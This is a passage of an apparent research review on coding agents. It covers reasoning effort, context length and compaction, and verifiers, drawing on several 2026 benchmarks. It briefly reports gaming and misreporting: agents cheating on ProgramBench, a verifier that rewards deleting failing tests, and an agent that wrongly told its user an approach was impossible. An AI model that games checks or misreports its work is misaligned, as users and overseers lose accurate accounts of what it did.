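| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
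| Claude Opus 5 | 17 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

At high effort, Sonnet 5 solved seven tasks that it had failed at low effort and failed none that it had solved, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But Weinberger and Hozez had chosen extra-high against low effort as their main comparison, where Sonnet 5 gained six tasks and lost one, which could be chance. When they ran those tasks again, only three of the six gains recurred. In all three, the low-effort run had missed some of the code that needed changing. Agents in ChainSWE often made the same kind of mistake, so extra thinking may help agents plan such changes. The effort setting made no clear difference for Opus 5, and in one extra-high run the agent changed too much and broke tests that had been passing.

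On an easier set of eight tasks, the same two models solved them all at low effort. Maximum effort brought no improvement and cost 1.5 to 2.8 times as much per success.

In *GameASG-Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 47 complete browser games from written specifications. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 7 games that met every core requirement at low reasoning effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum. Each game was run only once, so the difference between 19 and 18 is too small to interpret, but the rise from 7 to 19 is unlikely to be luck. The share of core checks passed rose from 71.7% to 82.7% and then 86.7%, so the games did improve at maximum effort, even though no more of them met every core requirement.

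Zhang and colleagues also kept effort at the maximum and restricted the agent's tools. With no tools, the model again completed only 7 games. When it could read and write files and check syntax, but not run the game, it completed 9, so thinking about whether a game works was evidently a poor substitute for running it.

More reasoning helps less with reverse engineering, in which an agent works out what a compiled program does without its source code. In *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on a hard set of puzzles fell from 51.7% at low effort to 44.8% at extra-high effort. GPT-5 and a Codex model did worse than their baseline at medium effort and better at the highest setting. When agents had failed because they ran out of budget or gave up, a larger budget or an instruction to persist led to success in only 10% to 15% of the attempts. Benkraouda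 and colleagues conclude that most failures came from a lack of competence rather than resources.

Raising reasoning effort adds nothing on tasks where low effort already succeeds, but it can add a lot on harder tasks, mostly in the step from low to high. The SlopCodeBench results in which Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly worse at a higher setting don't contradict this, because they started from medium effort. The pattern therefore doesn't undermine the forecast's third premise, as it would if more effort helped only on easy tasks.

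### Raising effort after a failed check

If high effort is wasteful on easy tasks, an agent could start at low effort and retry at the highest setting only when a check rejects its work. Sun and colleagues call this laddering. Compared with using extra-high effort every time, laddering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%.

Laddering matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark, which was guaranteed by the way Sun and colleagues calculated the results. They used runs they already had, with the benchmark's official tests as the check, so a task counted as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort run had solved it. Part of the benefit comes from having a second attempt. In the DeepSWE table, two attempts at extra-high effort beat laddering for all four models, though for GPT-5.6 Sol they cost $6.04 per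 task, compared with $3.80 for laddering.

Without the official tests, the advantage may disappear. Weinberger and Hozez simulated a rule that raised effort when a run showed signs of difficulty, which happened on about two-thirds of the 25 hard tasks. For Sonnet 5, the rule did about as well as always using extra-high effort. For Opus 5, it did worse than always using low effort. Models also can't reliably choose a setting at the start. When Sun and colleagues asked models to pick one from the task description, their choices did not consistently beat random ones.

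### Gains that appear only between models

Comparing effort settings may understate the value of better reasoning. Every setting uses the same trained model, so the comparison can't detect gains from training that help at every setting. One such gain may be that a model needs less reasoning to do the same work. On a set of easy coding tasks, Weinberger and Hozez found that Kimi K3 succeeded in all 72 of its runs and typically used 55 reasoning tokens, while two earlier Kimi models used 195 and 351.

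Differences between models are large. Claude Opus 5 at low effort solved as many of the 25 hard repairs as Claude Sonnet 5 did at extra-high effort, at $0.75 per solved task instead of $3.00. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort beat Luna and Terra at extra-high. But a better model at low effort doesn't always beat a weaker one at higher effort. On DeepSWE, Luna's two attempts at extra-high effort succeeded more often than Sol's two at low effort, 70.6% against 59.6%.

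As the objection says, effort settings measure only part of what reasoning contributes, but the remaining differences between these models may also come from size, knowledge and training for tool use. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) gives an example from office tasks. In early 2024, GPT-4's errors came most often from failing to follow the required format for actions, a problem that today's best models no longer have. The paper attributes this improvement to training in tool use and to software that forces the model's output into a valid format. Only the training changes the model, and neither has much to do with reasoning through a problem.

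Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning is more informative. Wang and colleagues did this with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths with a code interpreter, questions about images, and ALFWorld. Rewarding only the final result changed success rates by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. When they also rewarded runs in which more of the tool calls worked, success rates rose by 4.1 to 9.8 points over the untrained models. The largest gain was in ALFWorld, where Qwen3-8B went from 31.4% to 41.2%, although rewarding only the final result had not helped it.

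So the benefit depends on what the training rewards, and a model can learn to avoid errors as well as to solve problems. However, these models are small, their tasks are much shorter than a software project, and leading developers train with far more computing power. To measure how much trained reasoning helps with engineering, researchers would need to take versions of one large model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and test them on tasks of increasing length, using the same number of tokens. Developers have such versions, but outside researchers usually see only the finished model.

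## Whether agents need longer context

GPT-5.6 Sol has an advertised context window of about 1.05 million tokens, more than the whole of *War and Peace*. This is the most text the service will accept at once, but the model's effective context, the length within which it uses information reliably, may be much shorter. An agent can also work with text outside its context by opening a file, searching a codebase or querying a saved log of its earlier work. The value of a larger window therefore depends on how well the agent uses its current window and how well it retrieves text from outside it.

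### What a long context costs

To generate each new token, a standard model reads stored results for every token already in the context. Doubling the context therefore about doubles the data the model reads per new token and the memory the server needs to hold it. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on cost using rented servers. With a window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much with GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much with Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much with Qwen 3 Coder Next.

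Providers usually charge the same price per token at any context length, but customers pay for the history again each time the harness resends it.

### Why accuracy can fall inside the window

Models often become less accurate as their input grows, an effect known as context rot. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens did worse at the longer length. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, made up answers 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000.

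Newer models have largely overcome this problem when they only need to find a fact in the text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of recall with state tracking, which means working out how things stand after a long series of changes. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other leading models scored close to the maximum on recall. But when they had to follow coins moving between piles, or orders in a simulated market, they often did no better than a naive guess. Models trained to reason often did worse than the versions they were trained from, partly because they reached their output limit before answering.

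One of the LEAPS tasks shows a model some files and a long series of changes to them, then asks for a few lines of the final version. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, but a coding agent would just open the current file. The result is therefore more relevant to information that no file records, such as which explanations of a bug the agent has already ruled out.

Longer text alone may do little to reduce a model's accuracy. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested two recent models on questions about networks of linked facts hidden in long texts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difficulty of the question seems to matter more. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did well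 on easy questions about long texts, but all their scores dropped sharply as the questions got harder.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) offers an explanation, though it tested only five small open models. When irrelevant text surrounded the fact the models needed, four of the five remained at least 97% accurate. Adding a single statement that gave a conflicting value for the same fact made the loss of accuracy 9 to 110 times larger. The share of the model's attention that went to the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained only 2% to 8%.

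An agent's history is full of conflicting statements. It may contain five versions of the same function and test results from before and after a fix. If the finding holds for large models, removing outdated material could help a coding agent more than a larger context window would.

### The case for a larger window

An agent can miss relevant code if it reads only what its searches return. Suppose the online shop from earlier has a script that sends each day's orders to a courier and reads the address column straight from the database. A search for uses of the shop's address functions won't find the script, but a model with all the code in its context might notice that the script depends on that column.

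*Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) gives an example from PyFilesystem, a Python library. To write the function iteratepath, a model needed another function, normpath, in its context. One existing tool fetched the five most similar pieces of code, but normpath was not among them. Another followed the file's imports, which didn't help because both functions are in the same file. *TypeScript Repository Indexing for Code Agent Retrieval* (2026) points out that similarity doesn't capture which functions call each other.

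These examples are stronger evidence against simple retrieval tools than for large context windows, because an agent can search repeatedly and follow up on what it finds. The average codebase in SWE-bench has over four million tokens, so it would not fit in a million-token window.

There is better evidence that compaction, which replaces an agent's history with something shorter, can lose important information. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B was writing an extension for a harness called Pi. The user wanted text copied with the mouse to paste without stray line breaks. The agent worked out that it could intercept Pi's copy function and decided to do so. Its context then filled up, and the harness compacted it before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards the agent built a workaround and wrongly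 told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

Woolford and Suzuki restarted this session many times from just before the compaction and changed only what the agent could still see.

| What remained of the history | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|
| Everything, in a larger window | 15 of 15 |
| All messages word for word, with tool results removed and a recovery tool | 24 of 35 |
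| A summary by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A short mechanical digest, with a search tool | 12 of 35 |

The runs with the full history typically reached 297,000 tokens, so they needed a larger window than the original 176,000. They also read about twice as many tokens as the runs with a summary.

When GPT-6.1 Terra continued the same session, it kept to the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a version of the word-for-word record, but in none of 20 with a summary. Every summary described the investigation as finished, with no way found to intercept the copy function.

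Woolford and Suzuki chose this single case because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the figures don't show how often that happens. Pi also hides the agent's reasoning from the model that writes the summary, and the agent had stated its decision only in that reasoning. Some of the workarounds were also reasonable designs. But the experiment shows that a longer context window can preserve a decision that a summary loses.

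Compaction can also drop instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on ProgramBench, whose prompt contains three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.9 from the tenth. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary is also missing from later ones. However, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

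Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. By an AI judge's count, the next summary dropped 6% of the features the user had asked for, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the shop example, the agent would probably remember to add multiple addresses but might forget not to touch the payment code.

### Compaction after every action

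Belcak and colleagues argue that agents don't need long contexts at all. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of multi-step tasks, three of which involve coding or work at a command line, and compared three ways of managing the history:

- Full history, in which every action and result stays in one conversation.
- Periodic compaction, in which the model writes a short brief whenever the conversation passes a set length, and the harness starts a new conversation with the original task and the brief.
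- Single-action compaction, in which the model takes one action, sees the result, updates its brief and starts again.

Periodic compaction was tested at 22 combinations of benchmark and length limit, with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, it changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, and by between −3.3 and +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most five of the 22 combinations.

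Belcak and colleagues tried single-action compaction on two of the benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Best periodic compaction | Single-action compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

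With single-action compaction, the context in a typical run peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens, yet the models did nearly as well as with their full history, or better. The results are weaker evidence that compaction improves accuracy, because the third column shows the best of four length limits, which favours compaction, and the 5.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to only five of its 89 tasks.

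Belcak and colleagues found that a brief about the work still to do worked better than a summary of everything that had happened. The best briefs contained a nearly exact copy of the task, what the agent was doing and planned to do next, and the facts and files it would need.

Both models' scores fell most on FRAMES, a set of questions that require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. Every length limit lowered both models' scores there, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Briefs that sometimes leave out a fact that matters later could explain this.

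Weaker models' scores fell more. With context limited to 16,000 tokens, Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because its long outputs left little room to make progress between compactions. Four other open models lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points.

The savings are also uncertain. Belcak and colleagues estimate that periodically compacting the context would cut the cost of these tasks by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8, but they assume that providers would charge much less for tokens in short contexts. At current list prices, compaction cut the cost of running Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified by 10% to 30% but raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol by 10% to 21%.

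### What a summary must lose

Belcak and colleagues describe a task that compaction makes impossible to do reliably. An agent uses a tool to toss a coin n times, and someone may later ask for the result of any toss. There are 2^n possible sequences of results, but a summary of B bits can take at most 2^B forms. Once n is larger than B, at least two sequences must produce the same summary. If someone asks about a toss on which those sequences differ, the agent can't be sure of the answer.

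*KVMem* (2026) makes the same argument about compaction in general. Most of what a real summary leaves out will never matter, but the model has to choose what to leave out before it is clear what later steps will need.

The harness can easily solve the coin-toss problem by saving every message in a file and letting the agent read parts of it. The agent can then find the 5,000th toss by looking up the 5,000th entry, which requires only a small context window.

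The agent then has to find the right part of a long document. Belcak and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks by storing the documents as files that the agent could search. Scores were between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when the whole text was in the context. On AA-LCR, which asks questions about sets of reports averaging 100,000 tokens, searching the files raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 65% to 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 82% to 83%.

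The 40-point gain is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from a test with documents of up to about 500,000 tokens, some of which presumably didn't fit in Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. On LongBench v2, which includes questions about code repositories, selective reading made little difference to either model.

An agent can easily use a saved log when the question specifies exactly what to look up, as with the coins. The log helps less when the agent doesn't know that anything is missing. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, but scores didn't improve. On PaperBench, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers, two newer models scored about the same with the file as without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

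In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, 23 of the 35 agents with the mechanical digest lost the plan, even though they could search their earlier messages (but not their reasoning). The word-for-word record came with an explanation of what the harness had removed and how to recover it. With that explanation, 8 of 37 queries to the recovery tool were about earlier designs or decisions, compared with none without it. *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a related danger, in which the model treats a mostly correct summary as complete and doesn't reread the files.

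Some questions also depend on almost every line of the text. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which an agent that used compaction scored 70.5 on a set of research questions but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, which consists of such questions. Searching for a few passages would not help much there either, although a program that went through the text piece by piece might.

### How far the result reaches

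Most of the runs in Belcak and colleagues' study were too short to need a long context window. With the full history, the median run on the three coding and command-line benchmarks used between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. With a limit of 48,000 tokens, at least half of the runs on each benchmark never compacted, so they were effectively full-history runs and can't show much about the effect of compaction.

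Single-action compaction is a more demanding test because it affected every run. But an agent making a short bug fix needs to carry little information from one action to the next, so such fixes can't show whether a brief would preserve a system's design over several days.

Salle and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks, giving them up to ten hours to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs or train small language models. When the harness compacted the context at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well with compaction at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens and above.

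They used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each task twice per setting, so they could have missed a moderate loss. The tasks also had a fixed goal, and the agent could reread its progress from disk. Projects in which a customer keeps changing the requirements would be harder. All the runs that SWE-Marathon's harness summarised did fail, but those were probably the hardest runs to begin with.

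A larger window also wouldn't repair the damage that an agent's own earlier edits do to the code, as in ChainSWE.

The size of the context window probably doesn't limit strong models' success on short tasks. On longer projects, an agent needs to retain its decisions and instructions, and a larger window is only one way to do that.

### Notes, sub-agents and trained context management

The simplest alternative to a longer context is a memory file. The agent writes down its plan, its decisions and the user's instructions, and rereads them after each compaction. Instructions about how to work are especially worth recording, because the agent can't recover them from the code.

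The harness can do some of this automatically. Belcak and colleagues' harness put the original task into every new conversation, so any rules in the task survived. In Salle and colleagues' harness, the summary replaced the task as well. Copying the task would not preserve instructions that the user adds later, but Woolford and Suzuki's word-for-word record keeps every message from the user. Like summaries, the agent's own notes depend on its guess about what will matter, and they can also become outdated.

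A sub-agent is a separate run of a model with its own context. The main agent could ask one to find every program that reads the shop's address column. The sub-agent might read fifty files and return a list of six, adding only that list to the main agent's context. But if the sub-agent misses the courier script, the main agent can't tell from the list that it is missing. Salle and colleagues leave to future work whether sub-agents do better than compaction in the same harness.

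Developers can also train a model to manage its own context. Harnesses usually compact the context when the window is 90% to 95% full, which may be in the middle of a difficult repair. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains coding agents to choose a better moment, such as just after locating a bug. The agents first learn from 1,052 example runs in which a judge corrected bad compaction decisions, then from reinforcement learning that rewards only success at the task.

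Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, test a similar method with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. One tool compacts the agent's context by summarising its earlier messages and saving the originals, and another answers questions about the saved messages. During training, a much larger model reviews the agent's attempts. It adds a compaction where the agent is repeating itself without progress, and replaces one that comes too early with a more useful action. The agent continues from the corrected point, and training makes its choices more like those the larger model would make.

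| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No context management | 48.9% | 57.0% |
| Summary at a fixed limit (ReSum) | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| The two tools, without training | 50.8% | 63.5% |
| The two tools, with training in their use | 53.0% | 72.7% |
| The two tools, with training on GPT-5.5's outputs instead | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| The two tools, with both kinds of training | 56.4% | 73.4% |

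The full method added about 4 points on coding and 16 on research questions. On coding, training on GPT-5.5's outputs helped slightly more than training in context management, so some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model. On research questions, training on GPT-5.5's outputs alone didn't help, so better context management more likely explains the gain. The coding runs were again fairly short, with peak lengths averaging 50,000 to 59,000 tokens with and without the method.

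In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model for tasks that overflow its context window. They cut very long example runs into overlapping pieces and began each piece with the task description and the research paper to be reproduced. The model's average score on PaperBench rose from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100, and its average run grew from 115 turns to 733. The example runs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores higher on this benchmark, so the model may have learned better engineering from them as well as how to keep working after its context overflows.

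## How automatic validation helps agents

Even with better reasoning and a longer context, an agent needs a verifier to find out whether its code works. People use verifiers with agents in three ways.

A verifier gives an agent feedback during the work. An agent that is adding saved addresses to the online shop can run the tests, learn that the checkout page crashes for customers with no address, and fix it before moving on. The engineer can also use a verifier to choose among finished attempts, by having the agent do the whole job ten times and keeping a version that passes. In training, the verifier's scores determine which kinds of attempts the agent becomes more or less likely to make.

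A verifier that is good enough for one purpose may be poor for another. Feedback from a verifier should be informative, since an error message that names the faulty line helps an agent much more than the word "failed". A verifier used to select finished work only needs to accept or reject each attempt, but a bad attempt that it accepts goes straight to the customer. Training can tolerate a fair number of random mistakes. If a verifier accepts one bad attempt in ten at random, good attempts still earn the reward far more often than bad ones, so the model should still improve, but more slowly. Consistent mistakes are worse, since a verifier that accepts every attempt in which the agent deleted the failing test will train the model to delete tests.

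### Where the right answers come from

A test compares what a program does with what it should do, so it needs a source of correct answers. Software engineers call this source an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

Some oracles are easy to build. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and waits for it to crash. It requires no other information about the program, because a crash is wrong in almost any program. If a working version of the program exists, as in MirrorCode, its output is the right answer. General rules can also help. For example, compressing and then decompressing any file should return the original, although a program that leaves every file unchanged would also pass that test.

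Many faults have no easy automatic check, or "oracle". Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. If an online shop sends a parcel to the customer's newest address instead of the one the customer picked, nothing crashes. A test could catch the mistake, but only if its author had thought of the rule. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

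*TDFlow* (2025) presents a system in which agents write code to pass the tests they are given. With human-written tests that reproduced each bug, it solved 94.3% of SWE-bench Verified. When GPT-5 wrote the tests instead, they were unsound for many tasks, but the system solved 93.3% of the tasks where they were sound. The paper concludes that the main obstacle to human-level performance is now writing the tests rather than passing them.

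That conclusion is probably too strong. The human-written tests were presumably much the same as the ones used for scoring, so the agents could see most of the scoring criteria in advance. And the tasks for which GPT-5 wrote sound tests were probably those with clear bug reports, which would have been easier anyway. Still, strikingly few of these tasks remained unsolved once the agent had a correct, executable statement of what to achieve. The system could not correct a wrong test later. It still solved most tasks that had some bad tests, though less often as the share of bad tests rose.

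An oracle can also be too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) normally gives agents a list of requirements and a description of the interface along with each problem. Without these, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did significantly worse. According to the paper, the agents then produced a wider range of solutions, and the tests rejected valid ones that used other names or structures. Some of the drop may reflect real mistakes, since the missing text also described what the code should do.

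### Tests that agents write for themselves

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how useful it is for agents to check their work with tests they write themselves. They ran four models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with changed instructions and compared the results with published runs of the same models. Two models had often worked without writing tests, and the new instructions told them to write some. The other two had nearly always written tests, and the new instructions told them not to.

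| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 gives the clearest result, because it had written test files on only 12 tasks before and changed its behaviour on 93% of them afterwards. It used 20% more output tokens but solved the same number of tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write tests.

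The experiment doesn't show that the tests are useless. The results in the last two rows are consistent with a loss of about six points, and every agent could still run the project's existing tests or try its code with a one-off command. Of the 373 tasks on which DeepSeek actually stopped writing tests, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved only 28 that it had failed before. That comparison is less reliable than the overall one, because an agent may be more likely to write a test when a repair is going badly. The study also covers only short repairs and models from late 2025.

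Still, a benefit of two or three points is small for something agents spend so much effort on. One likely reason is the oracle problem, since an agent that misreads the task repeats the mistake in its tests. Another is that many of the test files check very little. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5's test files contained on average about 20 statements that print a value and only 5 that check one, so the agent was mostly using them to see what the program does. This may also be why the extra self-checking at higher reasoning effort so often left the result unchanged.

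Seeing what a program does when it runs can help an agent a lot. In GameASG-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed twice as many games when it could run them. This probably helps less with short bug fixes in a mature library, because the agent can make a good guess from the surrounding code.

### Choosing among several attempts

If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Using a perfect verifier to choose among those attempts would therefore raise the success rate from 20% to 89%. This requires more computing power but no change to the model.

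Real verifiers make mistakes. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, a the share of good work that the verifier accepts, and b the share of bad work that it accepts. Then

probability that an accepted result is right = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

A verifier might accept 95% of good work and 10% of bad work. Out of 100 attempts at a task the agent gets right 20% of the time, it would accept on average 19 of the 20 good results and 8 of the 80 bad ones, so an accepted result would be right 70% of the time. On a harder task the agent gets right 5% of the time, it would accept on average 4.75 good results and 9.5 bad ones, so an accepted result would be right only 33% of the time.

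The table shows what happens if the agent makes up to ten attempts and the engineer takes the first one that this verifier accepts.

| Success per attempt | Perfect verifier finds a good result | Imperfect verifier: right | Wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 67% | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 40% | 26% | 52% | 21% |

On the harder task, only a third of the results the verifier accepts are correct. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted result is correct.

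On the harder task, the verifier's acceptance raises the chance that a result is right from 5% to 33%, almost sevenfold, compared with three and a half times on the easier one. But an engineer who wants to delegate work needs to be able to trust the accepted results. For those on the harder task to be right 70% of the time, the verifier would have to accept only about 2% of bad work instead of 10%. So as agents take on harder tasks, their verifiers have to become stricter just to keep accepted work equally trustworthy, even though harder tasks usually have worse oracles.

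All the figures for ten attempts assume that the attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 give a rough idea of the difference this makes. The model solved 71.8% of the tasks in each of its two runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have solved 92% of the tasks at least once. The actual figure was 77%, because it solved 332 tasks both times and failed 114 both times. (The two runs had different instructions, but that should only make them less alike.) A perfect verifier choosing between the two runs' solutions would have added about 5 percentage points rather than 20. GPT-5's repeated runs on METR's tasks also tended to succeed or fail together.

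The verifier's mistakes may not be independent from one attempt to the next either. If neither the shop's tests nor the bug report covers old orders, most of the ten attempts will probably mishandle them, and the tests will miss the error every time.

### Twelve hours of feedback

Feedback lets an agent build on what it learned in its failed attempts, which selection throws away. The largest study of how much agents can achieve this way is *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The team gave agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks. The largest groups are scientific and machine-learning problems (39 tasks) and software engineering (36), and the rest include optimisation puzzles, office work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks would take human experts an estimated 57 hours each, on average.

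Each agent gets two kinds of feedback. In its own workspace, it can run tests, simulators or other tools without limit. It can also submit its work to a judge, a separate program that runs hidden tests in an environment the agent can't see and returns a score and sometimes a diagnosis. The agent has to wait between submissions. Zhu and colleagues also had the judge score the work at regular intervals, without notifying the agent, to follow its progress.

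They averaged each model's best score so far over all the tasks and fitted the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time spent working, S_max is the score that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β is the steepness. This is the same S-shape that METR uses for time horizons, but rising with the agent's working time instead of falling with the length of the task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. So most of the improvement came early, and the last two hours added only 0.4 points.

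The curve accounts for at least 99.7% of the variation in every model's average, but this is less impressive than it sounds. A best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the plateaus and jumps in individual runs, so almost any S-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers would fit closely. Zhu and colleagues tried three others, which had typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for their own. They also fitted their curve to the first six and a half hours and predicted the rest to within a point, but there was little change left to predict, since Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about three points after the sixth hour.

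Zhu and colleagues also offer a theory of the curve. They treat a task as a large number of small pieces, each worth part of the score, in which every piece the agent completes makes related pieces easier. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has so far, then

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. Solving this equation gives the fitted curve. The derivation assumes that the pieces help one another fairly evenly, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when a task has a bottleneck, a piece on which much of the rest depends. Many engineering projects have one, so the curve is a poor guide to how any one project will go or whether an agent will ever finish it.

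A rising best score could also be luck, because an agent that submits often enough will sometimes do better by chance. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. One group of runs worked continuously for 12 hours. The other spent the same time on six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch, and kept the best result. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1. Continuing from earlier work was therefore better than choosing the best of several fresh attempts, at least when each attempt lasted two hours, though some of the 6.9-point difference may have come from having time to finish larger pieces of work.

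Both groups had the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much its feedback helped, but one run shows how it can help. GPT-5.5 submitted its work 224 times while recreating the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, and only 27 of these submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The judge scored five parts of the work separately, so the agent could see which part was weakest, which a single pass or fail would not have shown. After many general edits had achieved little, the agent concentrated on the weakest part, the reconstruction of the two colliding objects' motion, and raised its score for that part from 64 to 89 within an hour.

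The judge also gives agents unusually good feedback. It scores their work during the run with the same hidden evaluation that decides the final result, whereas an engineer building something new can't submit it to the customer 224 times. EdgeBench therefore probably shows close to the most that current models can gain from feedback, rather than what they would gain in ordinary work.

Better models seem to get more out of the same feedback. On 18 tasks where all models started from similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) had an average gain in two hours about eight times that of GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). More of the later models' submissions improved on their previous best score, though these models didn't consistently submit more often.

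A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although it could access its files in both cases. This is better evidence for long context than most of the compaction experiments, because the tasks are long enough to fill the smaller window many times.

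### A compiler written by sixteen agents

The best-documented case of a verifier guiding a large project is the writing of a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch in early 2026. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

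No person supervised the agents while they worked. Each agent picked a problem, claimed it by saving a small text file, fixed it, merged its changes with the other agents' and started again in a fresh session. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the environment. In his experience the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He collected good test suites, watched for mistakes the agents kept making, and added tests for those. Late in the project the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up a system that ran the tests on every change and enforced the results more strictly.

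Carlini also had to design the tests' output for agents. Thousands of lines of results would fill the context window, so the tests printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a file, with the reason for each error on the same line as the word "ERROR" so that a text search would find it. Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, which let it notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered everything.

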